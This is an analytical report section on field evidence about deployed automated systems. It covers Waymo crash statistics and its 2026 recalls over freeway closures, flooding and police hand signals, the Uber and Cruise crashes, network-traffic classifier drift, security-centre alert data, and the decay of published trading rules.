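Waymo combines crashes from all its software and hardware versions. It argues that researchers do the same when they study automatic emergency braking across several manufacturers, and that splitting the data would make the results less certain. Pooling is reasonable for estimating how many crashes the service has prevented so far, but it makes a recent decline in performance hard to see.

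When its fleet had driven about 170 million miles, Waymo reported an 82% reduction in injury crashes. The figure was still 82% at 220 million and 271.3 million miles. But each figure includes all the earlier miles, so if the injury crash rate had doubled over the last 50 million miles, the overall reduction would have fallen only to about 79%. Waymo publishes the data behind each release, so outsiders can look at recent periods separately, though with fewer crashes to go on.

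New vehicles add to the problem because they start with almost no crash record of their own. For example, Waymo (2026) announced in October that a new version of its Ojai vehicle would soon carry passengers in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Las Vegas.

In June 2025, NHTSA raised the damage threshold for reporting minor crashes, so raw crash counts from before and after that date are hard to compare. Counts of crashes with injuries or airbag deployments should be less affected, because companies still have to report those crashes.

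### Disruption without a collision

Crash rates leave out failures that don't involve a collision, such as a car entering a closed lane and stopping in front of a fire engine. An account on thevergetoday.pages.dev (2026) describes a Waymo car that blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin in March 2026. According to the account, such events rarely appear in the data that companies must send to the federal government. A patient's death caused by such a delay would also be missing from the crash comparison.

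Crash rates can also miss collisions between other drivers who are avoiding a stopped driverless car. The federal order can require a report if someone alleges that the automated car contributed, but Waymo's comparison excludes crashes in which its car made no contact. This treats both sides equally, since human drivers who cause crashes without touching anyone are also missing from the police figures. However, a driverless fleet may cause this kind of harm differently, because one fault can stop many cars at once, as happened in the San Francisco blackout. If every car had stopped without being hit, the fleet's crash rate for that day would have been zero.

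### Dawn, dusk and turning

According to Jang's summary, Abdel-Aty and Ding (2024) compared 2,100 crashes of automated and driver-assisted vehicles with 35,113 crashes of human-driven vehicles, matching them by conditions. The automated and assisted vehicles were less likely to crash than human-driven ones in most matched situations, but they were 5.25 times as likely to crash at dawn or dusk and 1.98 times as likely when turning.

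Poor performance in low light would be a plausible case of covariate shift, since the same objects look different to a camera. But a study that includes only crashes, not uneventful trips, doesn't measure how much each group drives in low light. Suppose 10% of automated crashes and 2% of human ones happen at dawn or dusk. The odds ratio is then about 5.4, which could mean that automated cars crash more often in low light or that they do more of their driving at those hours.

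The study is also weak evidence about today's driverless cars. Its sample included driver-assistance systems, which leave a person responsible for driving. It appeared in 2024, and Waymo has driven more than four-fifths of its driverless miles since the end of that year.

Later results on turning look better for driverless cars. Jang compared driverless crashes from 2021 to 2024 with a national sample of crashes of human-driven cars. The share of crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path was 0.23 to 0.46 times as large for driverless cars as for human-driven ones. A language model sorted the crash descriptions into types, and Jang had no direct way to check its accuracy for this type. The two studies measure different things, and Jang doesn't try to reconcile them. Still, the 96% reduction in Waymo's intersection injuries makes a general weakness in turning unlikely for its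 current cars.

The result for dawn and dusk is largely untested on newer systems. Teoh and colleagues counted both as daylight, and Waymo's benchmark doesn't adjust for time of day.

### Other fleets

Federal rules require companies to report crashes but not mileage. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) says that only Waymo voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage, and that without such figures nobody can know how often other companies' cars crash.

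Teoh and colleagues counted 10 crashes through 2024 involving Zoox, which Amazon owns, that people might have reported to the police. The count includes crashes with a human supervisor on board. How Zoox's crash rate compares with the human average of 4.06 crashes per million miles depends on how far its vehicles drove. The rates would be equal if Zoox had driven about 2.5 million miles. Zoox's rate would be about 75% lower with 10 million miles and about two and a half times as high with 1 million.

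Tesla's robotaxi service started in 2025, after the period that the IIHS study covers. The federal order requires Tesla to report crashes involving both driverless cars and driver-assistance systems that need a human supervisor. Combining the two counts would reveal little about driverless performance, and outsiders can't calculate a driverless crash rate without mileage for the driverless cars alone.

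Baidu's Apollo Go runs its main service in China, where the US reporting order doesn't apply. Even if Baidu published its total mileage and crashes, a fair comparison would need crash rates for human drivers on the same Chinese streets, with similar definitions of a crash and an injury.

*Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) compared early records from San Francisco and found a higher crash rate for Cruise than for Waymo. Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, stopped driverless operations in 2023, and mileage was available for only a short period of its driving. Each company had driven about a million driverless miles or less. The difference in crash rates is a reason not to treat Waymo's later results as evidence about driverless cars in general.

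Researchers can compare the kinds of crashes that fleets have without knowing their mileage, although a fleet with a favourable mix of crashes could still crash far too often. Among rear-end crashes above a set severity, Jang found about 12 in which the driverless car hit the vehicle ahead for every 100 in which another vehicle hit it from behind. For human drivers the two numbers are equal. Without the dominant operator, the figure was 14 per 100, but the uncertainty interval ran from 0 to 45.

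These comparisons also rely on reports that the companies write themselves. Teoh and colleagues found redactions in nearly all the crash descriptions, and some companies had removed the whole text. Companies also fill in the reports differently. Waymo lists no operator for a driverless trip, while Cruise listed a remote one, so a researcher who selects only reports without an operator gets almost only Waymo crashes. The wording of the descriptions can also affect which vehicle appears to have hit the other. In 26 crashes, the recorded damage indicated that the automated car had hit the other vehicle, but Jang's language model classified only 7 of them that way from the companies' descriptions.

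## Field records of intrusion detectors and trading strategies

Vehicle crashes are usually reported, but an intrusion that a detector misses may leave no trace, and a trading firm has little reason to publish its losses. Field evidence on intrusion detectors and trading strategies therefore comes from the few organisations that have opened their records, interviews with staff, and strategies and funds whose returns are public.

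### A year of traffic on a live network

CESNET runs the Czech research and education network, which serves about half a million people at universities, hospitals and public offices. *CESNET-TLS-Year22* (Hynek, Luxemburk and colleagues, 2024) provides a sample of the network's encrypted traffic from all of 2022. A classifier must identify which of 180 web services a connection belongs to. It can't read the contents, so it relies on the sizes, directions and timing of the first 30 packets, along with a few summary statistics.

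Hynek and colleagues trained a separate neural network on each week's traffic and tested it on the weeks that followed. Average accuracy was 97.2% on held-out flows from the training week, 96.3% a week later and 90.5% after eight weeks, so the error rate more than tripled.

Most of this decline was gradual, but some events caused sudden drops. In week 6, CESNET restored a link to a partner network after a break of almost two months, which raised the share of Google traffic. Smaller drops occurred during the summer and autumn holidays and the weeks before Christmas, when staff and students use the network differently.

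The largest drop, in week 10, came from a change to the operators' own software. After Russia invaded Ukraine, floods of attack traffic, not aimed at the classifier, overwhelmed CESNET's monitoring probes, so the operators installed a version that no longer recorded retransmitted packets. The same connection now produced a different record. Wibowo and colleagues' scheme would class this as a change in the observation mechanism.

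Hynek and colleagues recommend treating the periods before and after the update as two datasets, which makes sense for measuring natural drift. But an operator has to deal with such updates, and a test that leaves them out will make a deployed classifier look more stable than it is.

The speed of the decline also depends on the classifier. In Soukup and colleagues' retraining experiment on the same data, the mean F1 score over the year was 0.55 without retraining and 0.86 with it. The lower score includes the months after the monitoring update, so it exaggerates the decline caused by natural ageing. Yet *When Handshakes Go Dark* (2026) reports that a different classifier, trained on the second week of January, still had a macro-F1 of 75% nearly a year later, after declining gradually across the same update. On CESNET's traffic in QUIC, a newer protocol, that classifier lost 10 points in three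 weeks. Hynek and colleagues attribute a steep drop in earlier tests on the QUIC data to a change in the size of the certificate that Google's servers send to prove their identity.

Drift alarms tracked these losses imperfectly. In the experiment by Soukup and colleagues, weekends almost triggered the alarm although accuracy hardly fell, while between May and July the retrained model got worse without triggering it. Drift was also uneven across the 159 services, of which 83 drifted at least once. Excluding the 28 that drifted most raised the retrained model's mean F1 to 0.91.

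Operators may also want a classifier to recognise services it has never seen. Abbasi (2026), in *Unknown-Traffic Detection, Calibration and Shortcut Reliance in Distilled Encrypted-Traffic Classifiers*, tested this on the weeks after the monitoring update, using services withheld from training. He compared a group of five neural networks with a single network, 112 times smaller, trained to imitate them. Over 35 weeks, the group's ability to detect unknown services declined faster than the small network's, and in two of three repetitions the small network was ahead after about three months. Abbasi had publicly registered the opposite prediction. His preprint covers traffic from one network and one family of models, but it gives reason to doubt that an advantage measured at launch will last.

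Holidays, new links, certificate changes and sensor updates alter harmless traffic, so they should also cause false alarms in an intrusion detector that has learned what normal traffic looks like. But the CESNET figures are probably optimistic for a detector that has to recognise attacks. Web services don't disguise themselves to avoid classification, and 177 of the 180 were present in every week, so the record contains almost no new services. Correct labels were also easy to get, because each connection includes the name of its server.

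### Alarms at one security centre

The most detailed long record of attacks comes from the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois. Yang, Chen and colleagues, in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, analysed 115.6 million network alerts from 2018 to 2022 and matched them with the centre's reports on successful attacks. Hand-written rules generated the alerts, so the record shows the conditions a learned detector would face but does not directly measure how one would perform.

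The centre's staff faced between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, of which about 0.01% related to a successful attack. The base-rate calculation predicts this kind of ratio when attacks are rare. But one incident can produce many alerts. Of the 1,156 alerts that the study tied to successful attacks, 1,101 came from a single break-in through a badly configured database, mostly because the intruder used the captured machine to attack others.

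Of the alerts from 2020 to 2022, at least 49% were "benign triggers", in which a rule correctly matched an event that had a legitimate explanation. Another 27% were failed attack attempts, and the researchers couldn't explain the remaining 24%. About a third of the benign triggers came from hired testers checking for a single flaw, Log4j, in early 2022, and roughly another third came from logging system failures. Within months, the defenders alone would have caused an abrupt shift for a detector that had learned normal alert volumes in 2021.

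Eleven successful attacks occurred during the period covered by the alert data, and the network alerts missed four of them. Account owners noticed two, and other tools or contacts found the rest. The alerts mainly caught noisy behaviour after a break-in, such as scanning other machines, and were of little use when someone logged in with a stolen password and took a few files. Rule changes helped detect repeated types of attack. After missing an intruder mining cryptocurrency, the centre wrote a new rule, which later caught an insider doing the same.

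Yang and colleagues point out that public datasets divide traffic into attacks and harmless flows, and that failed attempts fit neither label well. Labeling them as attacks trains the detector to raise more alarms that nobody needs to act on, while labeling them as harmless trains it to ignore the patterns of real attacks. Yang and colleagues also want researchers to test detectors with as few as 0.01% true attacks.

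The research centre had an unusually open network, and eleven attacks are too few to estimate a miss rate reliably. Four misses out of eleven gives an exact 95% confidence interval of about 11% to 69%. The true number of misses could also be higher, because the centre could only investigate attacks that someone eventually noticed.

### What analysts call a false alarm

Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21 in seven security centres, mostly in Britain. The title comes from one interviewee's estimate and isn't a measured rate. Of those surveyed, 14 agreed that their tools frequently raise false alarms, and 18 thought a human had to take part in detection.

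An earlier interview study by Kokulu and colleagues (2019) found that practitioners didn't regard false positives as a major problem. Alahmadi and colleagues attribute much of the conflict to how "false positive" is defined. Their interviewees separated false alarms, where no security event took place, from benign triggers. For example, one customer sold furniture called a drop table. The phrase is also a database command that attackers use, so every sale set off an alarm. Another team spent time investigating a surge of unfamiliar traffic before learning that colleagues had installed a new security tool.

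Any claim about precision depends heavily on whether such cases count as errors. A vendor could count the new tool's traffic as a correct detection because the pattern matched, while the analyst who spent an hour investigating it would not. Microsoft's 99% threshold for automatic isolation is hard to compare with analysts' experience without knowing which definition Microsoft uses.

Only two of the 20 practitioners in the survey used learned detectors. Interviewees blamed false alarms, general scepticism, a lack of past data to train on, and the absence of any body that could certify a model for government networks. One pointed out that people don't do the same thing every day, so a system that learns normal behaviour will keep raising alarms.

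Newer interviews suggest that this reluctance has extended to language models, though the main fear has changed. Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, interviewed 25 practitioners from 17 organisations between January 2025 and April 2026. Most valued language models for reports and summaries but rejected them for detecting attacks or analysing incidents. They worried less about false alarms than about staff trusting the model and missing an attack. Many still expected to adopt such tools because competitors would. Everyone interviewed had experience with language models, so the reluctance doesn't come from unfamiliarity.

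In interviews, analysts can describe what they believe about their tools, but not the attacks they never noticed. Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) tested performance instead in *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, showing 12 analysts at one European security operations centre (SOC) six cases based on its real alarms. 83% of their judgements about whether an alarm was genuine were correct, but only 39% of their explanations identified the actual cause. Neither expertise nor confidence predicted who would explain a case well.

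Analysts with a 17% error rate would add many wrong labels to the retraining data. But the researchers deliberately chose cases of varied difficulty, so the error rate on routine alarms may be lower. The poor explanations may be harder to fix, because an analyst who gives the right answer for the wrong reason may not notice when the cause of an alarm changes.

Vendors could answer many of these questions because they see alarms from thousands of networks, but they seldom publish how their detectors perform in the field. Hynek and colleagues say companies are reluctant to share traffic because it has business value. Customers choosing between two learned detectors usually have to rely on laboratory tests, vendors' claims or trials on their own networks, where they won't know which attacks both detectors missed.

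### Trading rules after publication

Markets offer a better natural experiment, because academics publish trading rules and anyone can calculate how they performed after publication. A typical rule ranks shares by some characteristic, such as their return over the past year, then buys those at one end of the ranking and bets against those at the other.

McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, studied 97 characteristics that earlier papers had found to predict American share returns. They compared the returns from trading on each characteristic in three periods: the original study's sample, the gap between the end of that sample and publication, and the years after publication. Returns were 26% lower in the gap and 58% lower after publication than in the original sample, so a strategy that had earned 1% a month would have earned 0.74% in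 the gap and 0.42% after publication.

Readers of the published paper can't have caused the first fall, but some traders may have seen early drafts, so McLean and Pontiff treat 26% as an upper limit on the effect of overfitting. They attribute the further 32 percentage points to traders who learned of the rule and competed its profits away. In control-system terms, losing the overfitted part involves no distribution shift, because that part was never real, and the rest of the decline is a strategic response.

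Two findings support this reading. Returns held up better in shares that are costly to trade, where competitors find it harder to exploit a rule. After publication, each rule's returns also moved more closely with those of other published rules, as expected if the same traders were using them all. Such crowding is dangerous when those traders have to sell at the same time, as they did in August 2007.

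The split is less certain than the overall decline. The three periods always come in the same order, so anything that changed with time, such as cheaper trading or faster computers, can look like an effect of publication. In *Why and How Systematic Strategies Decay*, Falck, Rej and Thesmar (2021) found that the year of publication alone explained 30% of the variation in how much rules lost, which fits either explanation. Signs of overfitting, such as the number of operations needed to calculate a signal, explained another 15%. Measures of how easily traders could exploit a rule added little.

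*Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?* presents a stronger objection to the view that publication causes most of the decay in returns. Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann searched 29,000 accounting ratios, without using theory, for ones that had predicted returns. After the original sample, these rules kept about half of their returns, much like the published ones. If publication were the main cause of decay, the unpublished rules should have lasted longer. However, the mined rules may have been more overfitted and so lost as much for a different reason, or traders may have found them privately.

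Jacobs and Müller (2020), however, tested 241 rules in 39 stock markets and found a reliable decline in returns after publication only in the United States. That pattern would make sense if traders mostly used the published rules on American shares, but a worldwide change in markets would not easily produce it.

Researchers have also disputed whether the original findings were sound. Hou, Xue and Zhang (2020) tested 452 rules and found that 65% failed a conventional significance test once they reduced the influence of very small companies. Chen and Zimmermann (2022) reproduced 98% of the 161 predictors that the original papers had clearly found significant. These results conflict less than they seem to, because Chen and Zimmermann followed the original methods, while Hou and colleagues tested whether the rules worked among companies large enough to matter to most investors. Jensen, Kelly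 and Pedersen (2023) found that most rules replicated and also worked in data from 93 countries.

A trading rule can be statistically real and still earn nothing. Chen and Velikov (2023) estimated that the average rule's expected profit was 0.04% a month after accounting for trading costs and the decline in returns after publication. Combining many rules raised this to around 0.5% a month. Learned trading algorithms often combine rules, so the decay of a single rule overstates what they would lose, unless their inputs all decay together.

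### Funds that use machine learning

Returns of actual funds reflect costs, price impact and the decisions of managers who override their models. *Do AI-Powered Mutual Funds Perform Better?* (Chen and Ren, 2022) found that American mutual funds using AI beat similar funds with human managers, partly because their trading costs were lower, but did not beat the market. Grobys, Kolari and Niang (2022) found that the most automated hedge funds earned at least half a percentage point a month more than those relying more on people.

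The hedge fund result is the less reliable of the two, because hedge funds choose whether to report to the databases that researchers use. A manager can run a fund privately, start reporting after a good year and stop after a bad one. Suppose 15 funds survive with an average return of 8%, while five others lose 12% and close. The average return for all 20 is only 3%. Sentient Investment Management, an early fund run largely by AI, closed in 2018, so a list of today's funds would omit it. Comparing two groups of hedge funds removes this bias only if funds in both groups fail and stop reporting at similar rates.

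A fund's description does not prove that it uses machine learning. In March 2024, the US Securities and Exchange Commission penalised two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, for false claims about their use of AI.

There is little public evidence of how funds using learned strategies behaved in recent market falls, because most figures combine them with other computer-driven funds. In August 2024, Japanese shares fell 12% in a day, and in April 2025 new American tariffs caused a worldwide fall followed by a rapid rebound. Trend-following funds lost money in both episodes, but many of them use simple rules rather than learned models. Tests that cover only crashes would also miss some losses. Goldman Sachs estimated that computer-driven stock pickers lost about 4% between early June and late July 2025, while the market as a whole was rising.

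Hedge fund data usually consist of monthly returns, which hide much of what a fund did during a crash. The S&P 500 index fell about 11% in the first six trading days of April 2025 but ended the month down less than 1%. A fund that held its shares throughout and one that sold and bought back at similar prices could report the same monthly return, even though the second had added to the selling.

Exchange-traded funds publish their holdings, so outsiders can see more of their trading. The International Monetary Fund's *Global Financial Stability Report* of October 2024 found that AI-driven funds replaced their holdings about once a month, while typical actively managed share funds did so less than once a year. Several AI-driven funds traded even more during the March 2020 turmoil. This agrees with the heavy selling by language-model traders in Wang's replay of the same crash, but faster trading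 alone doesn't show that the funds made the fall worse.

### How much decision-making is automated

Surveys of firms give a rough idea of how widely such systems are used. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey conducted with the Financial Conduct Authority, found that 75% of firms used AI, up from 58% in 2022. The UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* says the two regulators are working on an update.

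Respondents in 2024 said that 55% of their uses of AI involved some automated decision-making, and 24% of those were semi-autonomous, according to Financial Reporter's *75% of financial services firms using AI*. They described only 2% of uses as fully autonomous. These percentages count every use equally, regardless of how many decisions it makes or how much money it controls, so a chatbot that drafts letters counts as much as a program that places a million orders a day.

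Finextra's *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags* reports that the survey covered 118 firms and that nearly half of those using AI said they only partly understood it. This admission is fairly credible, since firms have little to gain from making it. Their answers about human oversight deserve more caution, because a firm can accurately report that staff review a system's decisions without knowing how often the reviewers catch a mistake.

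Outside suppliers provided a third of all the uses that firms reported, up from 17% in 2022, and the three largest accounted for 44% of the model providers that firms named. If many firms rely on the same model, an update or a fault could change their behaviour on the same day. The survey can't show how likely this is in trading, because its headline figures combine trading with banks' and insurers' other activities.

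## Incident reports on driverless cars

An incident report reconstructs one event, or several similar ones, from a car's logs, video and witness accounts. A driverless car records what its sensors detect and the actions its planner selects, so investigators can often trace the causes step by step and ask which change would have prevented the event. A crash rate can't show these causes. A single well-documented event is also enough to prove that a failure is possible.

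An investigation can't establish how often a failure happens. Investigators only learn of events that someone notices, and people mostly notice the ones that cause injuries or end up on video. NHTSA opened its inquiry into Waymo cars and school buses after a media report of one incident, and then had to look for others. Calculating a rate also requires a count of the times the cars got it right, such as the number of closed lanes they passed correctly, and Waymo's recall filings don't give one.

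Those filings, which the company writes and the regulator publishes, are the main public record of Waymo's failures in 2026. They are formal statements to a federal agency, so their dates and counts are probably reliable, but they contain little about causes. The form's field for the cause of a defect is blank in the filings on flooding and on freeway construction zones.

### Freeway construction zones in April and May

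Waymo extended its driverless service to freeways in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area in November 2025, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. It added freeway service in Miami in May 2026 and in Austin in September.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) records that Waymo cars in Phoenix, one on April 11 and five on April 19, failed to recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars responded to closures. On May 18, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes where construction was under way. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day. On June 8 it decided to recall 3,871 vehicles, all of which had the fifth-generation driving system and could use freeways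 without a driver.

The cars also kept driving after they entered the construction zones. In CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*, passenger Elliot Slade describes a May trip from San Mateo to San Francisco. He saw construction signs, lights and police, and says the car sped up. Police chased it until it left the highway for a residential neighbourhood.

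Waymo gave two causes, joined by "and/or". The software wrongly put avoiding other freeway hazards first, or it failed to recognise the construction zone. A simple model shows why the difference matters. Suppose a planner can stay in its lane near some hazard, at a cost of $h$, or move into a lane that might be closed. It moves over when

$$w\,q < h,$$

where $q$ is the probability it gives to the lane being closed and $w$ is the cost it assigns to driving in a closed lane. With $h = 5$ and $w = 100$, the car moves over whenever $q$ is below 5%. Raising $w$ to 1,000 corrects the priority and lowers that threshold to 0.5%. But if the software has missed the cones and puts $q$ at 0.1%, the car still moves over, and only better recognition would stop it. A very high $w$ has its own cost, because the car would also refuse an open lane that it thought had a 1% chance of being closed. (These numbers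 are invented, since Waymo hasn't published how its planner weighs such choices.)

In its first recall filing with NHTSA, on June 17, Waymo promised only general improvements in avoiding construction zones and detecting when a car was inside one. According to the more specific amended filing of July 2, the new software recognises freeway construction zones better, gives them more priority over other hazards, and slows the car when it may be inside one. It also responds better to emergency vehicles there. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned construction zones in advance and make remote staff better able to help a car that enters one. It began updating the cars on June 16, started returning to freeways on June 25, and had updated every driverless car by June 29.

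### New incursions in the autumn

Waymo's cars were entering closed freeway lanes again by the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the company's November filing lists eight incidents between October 1 and November 6 and three more on November 9. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless cars in the state, said that three cars drove into a construction zone on November 5 and another tried to get past a police traffic break on November 6, according to *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026).

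In a traffic break, a patrol car with its lights on weaves slowly across all the lanes to hold back the vehicles behind it. Police do this to clear debris or deal with an accident ahead, Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*. During one such break, a Waymo car briefly drove onto the shoulder to overtake before police blocked the shoulder as well.

Combining these accounts gives the following order of events:

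| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| October 1 to November 6 | Eight closed-lane incidents |
| November 5 | By the DMV's account, three cars enter a construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame |
| November 6 | A car tries to pass a traffic break on Interstate 280; Waymo limits its cars' exposure to closed lanes |
| November 9 | Three more cars enter lanes that crews had closed with cones |
| November 11 | California bars Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, and Waymo suspends freeway rides nationwide |
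| November 19 | Waymo files two recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles |

Many readers learned the details of the recalls only on November 30, when Rivers described the filings. One early report put the number of vehicles at 3,871, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*, but that was the June figure. The November recalls cover more vehicles because they include both the fifth- and sixth-generation systems.

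It is less clear whether the three cars of November 5 are the same as the three of November 9. Rivers treats them as separate, in which case the Burlingame cars are probably among the first eight. But the DMV didn't mention November 9 when it explained its order of November 11, which would be odd if three more cars had entered a Californian construction zone two days earlier. Either the later event happened in another state, the DMV left it out, or one of the dates is wrong. Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* places the three Burlingame entries on separate occasions, while Kelety describes a single incident. The filing's total is eleven in any case.

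The DMV called Waymo's driverless freeway driving "an imminent hazard to public safety". The agency will review its order once Waymo provides evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other roadway situations. At the end of November, Waymo was still working on a remedy.

Waymo says that none of the eleven incidents caused a collision or an injury, so they would not appear in the fleet's crash rates. Eleven incidents without a collision are only weak evidence that such incursions are harmless. If the incidents were independent, a collision risk of up to about 24% per incursion would still be consistent with that record. The people most at risk are road workers, who have little protection from a car at freeway speed.

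### Why the June remedy did not prevent them

Some of the autumn incidents fell outside the June recall because they involved traffic breaks rather than construction zones. In a traffic break, a car has to infer from one moving patrol car that every lane ahead is closed. So the November recall covers closed freeway lanes in general. But the June remedy should have covered the cars that drove into lanes marked with construction cones. The DMV noted that the November incidents came after Waymo had taken corrective action over similar incidents in May. No public document explains why the corrected software still failed, so any explanation is partly inference.

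Something seems to have changed in the autumn. Waymo listed no incidents in the 98 days between June 25, when freeway driving resumed, and October 1, but eleven in the next 40 days. Even if those eleven cars met only four separate closures, at the same rate cars would have met about ten closures in the earlier period, and the chance of their meeting none would be less than 1 in 10,000. This assumes that Waymo's list starts with the first incident after the remedy. If the company only reviewed its logs from October 1, there may have been earlier incidents that it didn't list.

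If the change is real, more exposure could explain part of it, because Waymo extended freeway service to Austin in September and its fleet was growing. The newer vehicles could also be a cause, because their new sensors change how the same cones appear to the software, which is a shift in the observation mechanism. The June recall covered only fifth-generation cars, but *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that the autumn incidents involved both generations. The new sensors can't be the whole explanation if fifth-generation cars with the remedy failed too.

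The spring incidents may also have been too few and too similar for the software to learn much from them. If seven cars running the same software meet the same cones on the same night, they provide closer to one example than seven. The number of sites involved on May 18 isn't in the filing, but the thirteen spring incursions happened on only three dates. Engineers could have fixed how the software handled those layouts without fixing how it handled others, as we would expect from the heavy-tail argument.

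Another possibility is that the remedy corrected how the system prioritized hazards but not how it recognized them. Wilkins quotes the November defect as "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes, and the description doesn't mention other hazards taking precedence. This is consistent with a recognition problem, but the wording of a company's one-sentence description is weak evidence.

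The restriction of November 6 failed within three days. Wilkins calls it a software update, but Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, a Vietnamese account of the filing, describes it as a change to the conditions in which the cars could drive. The second description better fits the restriction's stated purpose of reducing exposure to closed lanes. Restrictions of that kind work only if the operator knows where the closures are. On November 11, Waymo removed the cars from freeways altogether, which doesn't require that knowledge.

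### A car that detected the water

The flooding recall came after floodwater washed an empty Waymo car off the road in San Antonio on April 20, according to Texas Public Radio's *Waymo and Tesla brought driverless cars to San Antonio in 2026* (2026). Waymo told NHTSA that the car had already detected the water and slowed down.

A failure to see the water therefore can't explain the event. The software may have detected the surface but misjudged the depth, which would still be partly a perception problem. Or it may have judged the danger correctly but had no rule that prioritised stopping over continuing slowly. Waymo said the defect was limited to higher-speed roads, which favours the second explanation, because stopping in a lane where others drive at 40 mph is also risky, and a planner has to weigh that risk against the water. But a faster road also leaves less time to judge depth, so the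 evidence doesn't settle which explanation is right.

On the day of the incident, Waymo put interim limits on where and when its cars could drive. On May 11, NHTSA noted in *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026) that a permanent remedy was still under development, and told Waymo to file a description of it. CBS News reports that Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas that month because its cars were entering flooded streets, which suggests that the first restrictions were too narrow. By October, Waymo said it had fixed the problem.

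### A hand signal that the car lost

Waymo's other November recall concerns a collision at an intersection where police were directing traffic by hand. On May 8, 2026, an officer signalled a Waymo car to stop, and it stopped at the line. Crossing traffic then hid the officer from the car's sensors. When the intersection looked clear, the car drove off without a signal to go and collided with a vehicle that emerged from behind a large obstruction. According to Tiền Phong, Waymo found that its software did not reliably keep following a command while the person who gave it was out of view. The company says it knows of no other collision with this cause.

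The car detected the officer's signal correctly but failed to remember it. When traffic hid the officer, the measurement $y_k$ changed, but the state $x_k$ did not, because the order to stop still applied. A controller that relies too much on its latest measurement will treat a change in the measurement as a change in the state. This can happen without any shift in the surroundings, since vehicles often hide people at intersections. The school-bus defect in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) is outwardly similar, because a car again stopped correctly and then set off too early.

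Waymo began sending out the correction in mid-September, according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that the company finished on November 6. The fleet therefore drove for about four months before any car received the correction, and the last cars received it after almost six. AutoSpies attributes part of the delay in publishing the recall to discussions between Waymo and NHTSA about how driverless cars should handle manual traffic control.

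### Uber in Tempe, 2018

The fullest public account of a failed prediction concerns a much older system, an Uber test car that killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of March 18, 2018. She was pushing a bicycle across a road away from any crossing. A safety driver sat behind the wheel. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal accident investigator, published its findings in 2019.

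The sensors on Uber's car detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact. At about 44 mph, the car was then roughly 110 metres from her, and hard braking on a dry road would have stopped it in about 28 metres. The software never classified her as a pedestrian, but switched between labelling her a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the label changed, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. It therefore kept treating her as stationary or as moving along a neighbouring lane. Uber's design also did not account for pedestrians crossing the road outside a marked crossing.

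Uber's software did not predict a collision with the pedestrian until 1.2 seconds before impact, when the car was about 24 metres away and too close to stop. Immediate hard braking could have cut the impact speed from 39 mph to about 17 mph, but Uber had programmed a one-second delay before any emergency manoeuvre because false alarms had been making the car brake unnecessarily.

Uber relied on the safety driver to handle such emergencies and had switched off the car's built-in automatic braking while its own system was driving. The driver was looking at a phone. The NTSB named this inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor safety management among the contributing factors. An investigator who examined only the software would have missed both, though the prediction fault and the one-second delay would still have been dangerous with any inattentive driver.

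### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

On October 2, 2023, a car with a human driver hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then pulled over towards the side of the road, dragging her about 20 feet beneath it at up to 7.7 mph.

Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise's lawyers hired, examined the logs and found that the software had misread the collision as an impact on the side of the car. The software was supposed to clear the lane after a minor side impact, so the car pulled over. It had also lost track of the woman, although a side camera still showed her legs. Pulling over is reasonable after most small collisions, but here it made her injuries worse. Cruise recalled 950 cars the next month and changed the software so that they would stay put after a crash like this one.

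Cruise's first reports to NHTSA left out the dragging, and the company later admitted to filing a false report. Anyone relying on those reports would have recorded a collision that a human driver started and the Cruise car could do little to avoid, and would have missed the more serious failure. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits that October, and a State Assembly background paper lists Cruise as the company that lost both its deployment and driverless testing permits.

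### Sorting the failures

These cases fall into four types. In a recognition failure, the software misses or misreads something its sensors could have detected. In a prediction failure, it detects an object but wrongly predicts how the object will move. In a priority failure, it has the relevant facts but follows the wrong rule when two rules conflict. In the last type, the car's next action after an error makes the earlier mistake worse.

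| Incident | Main failure | Other failures | Basis for the classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix ramps, April 2026 | Recognition | Behaviour after the first error | Stated by Waymo |
| Bay Area closures, May 2026 | Priority or recognition | Behaviour after the first error | Waymo named both causes without separating them |
| Closed lanes, October and November 2026 | Recognition | Behaviour after the first error | Short description by Waymo |
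| Traffic break, November 2026 | Recognition or priority | None known | Inference from video and police action |
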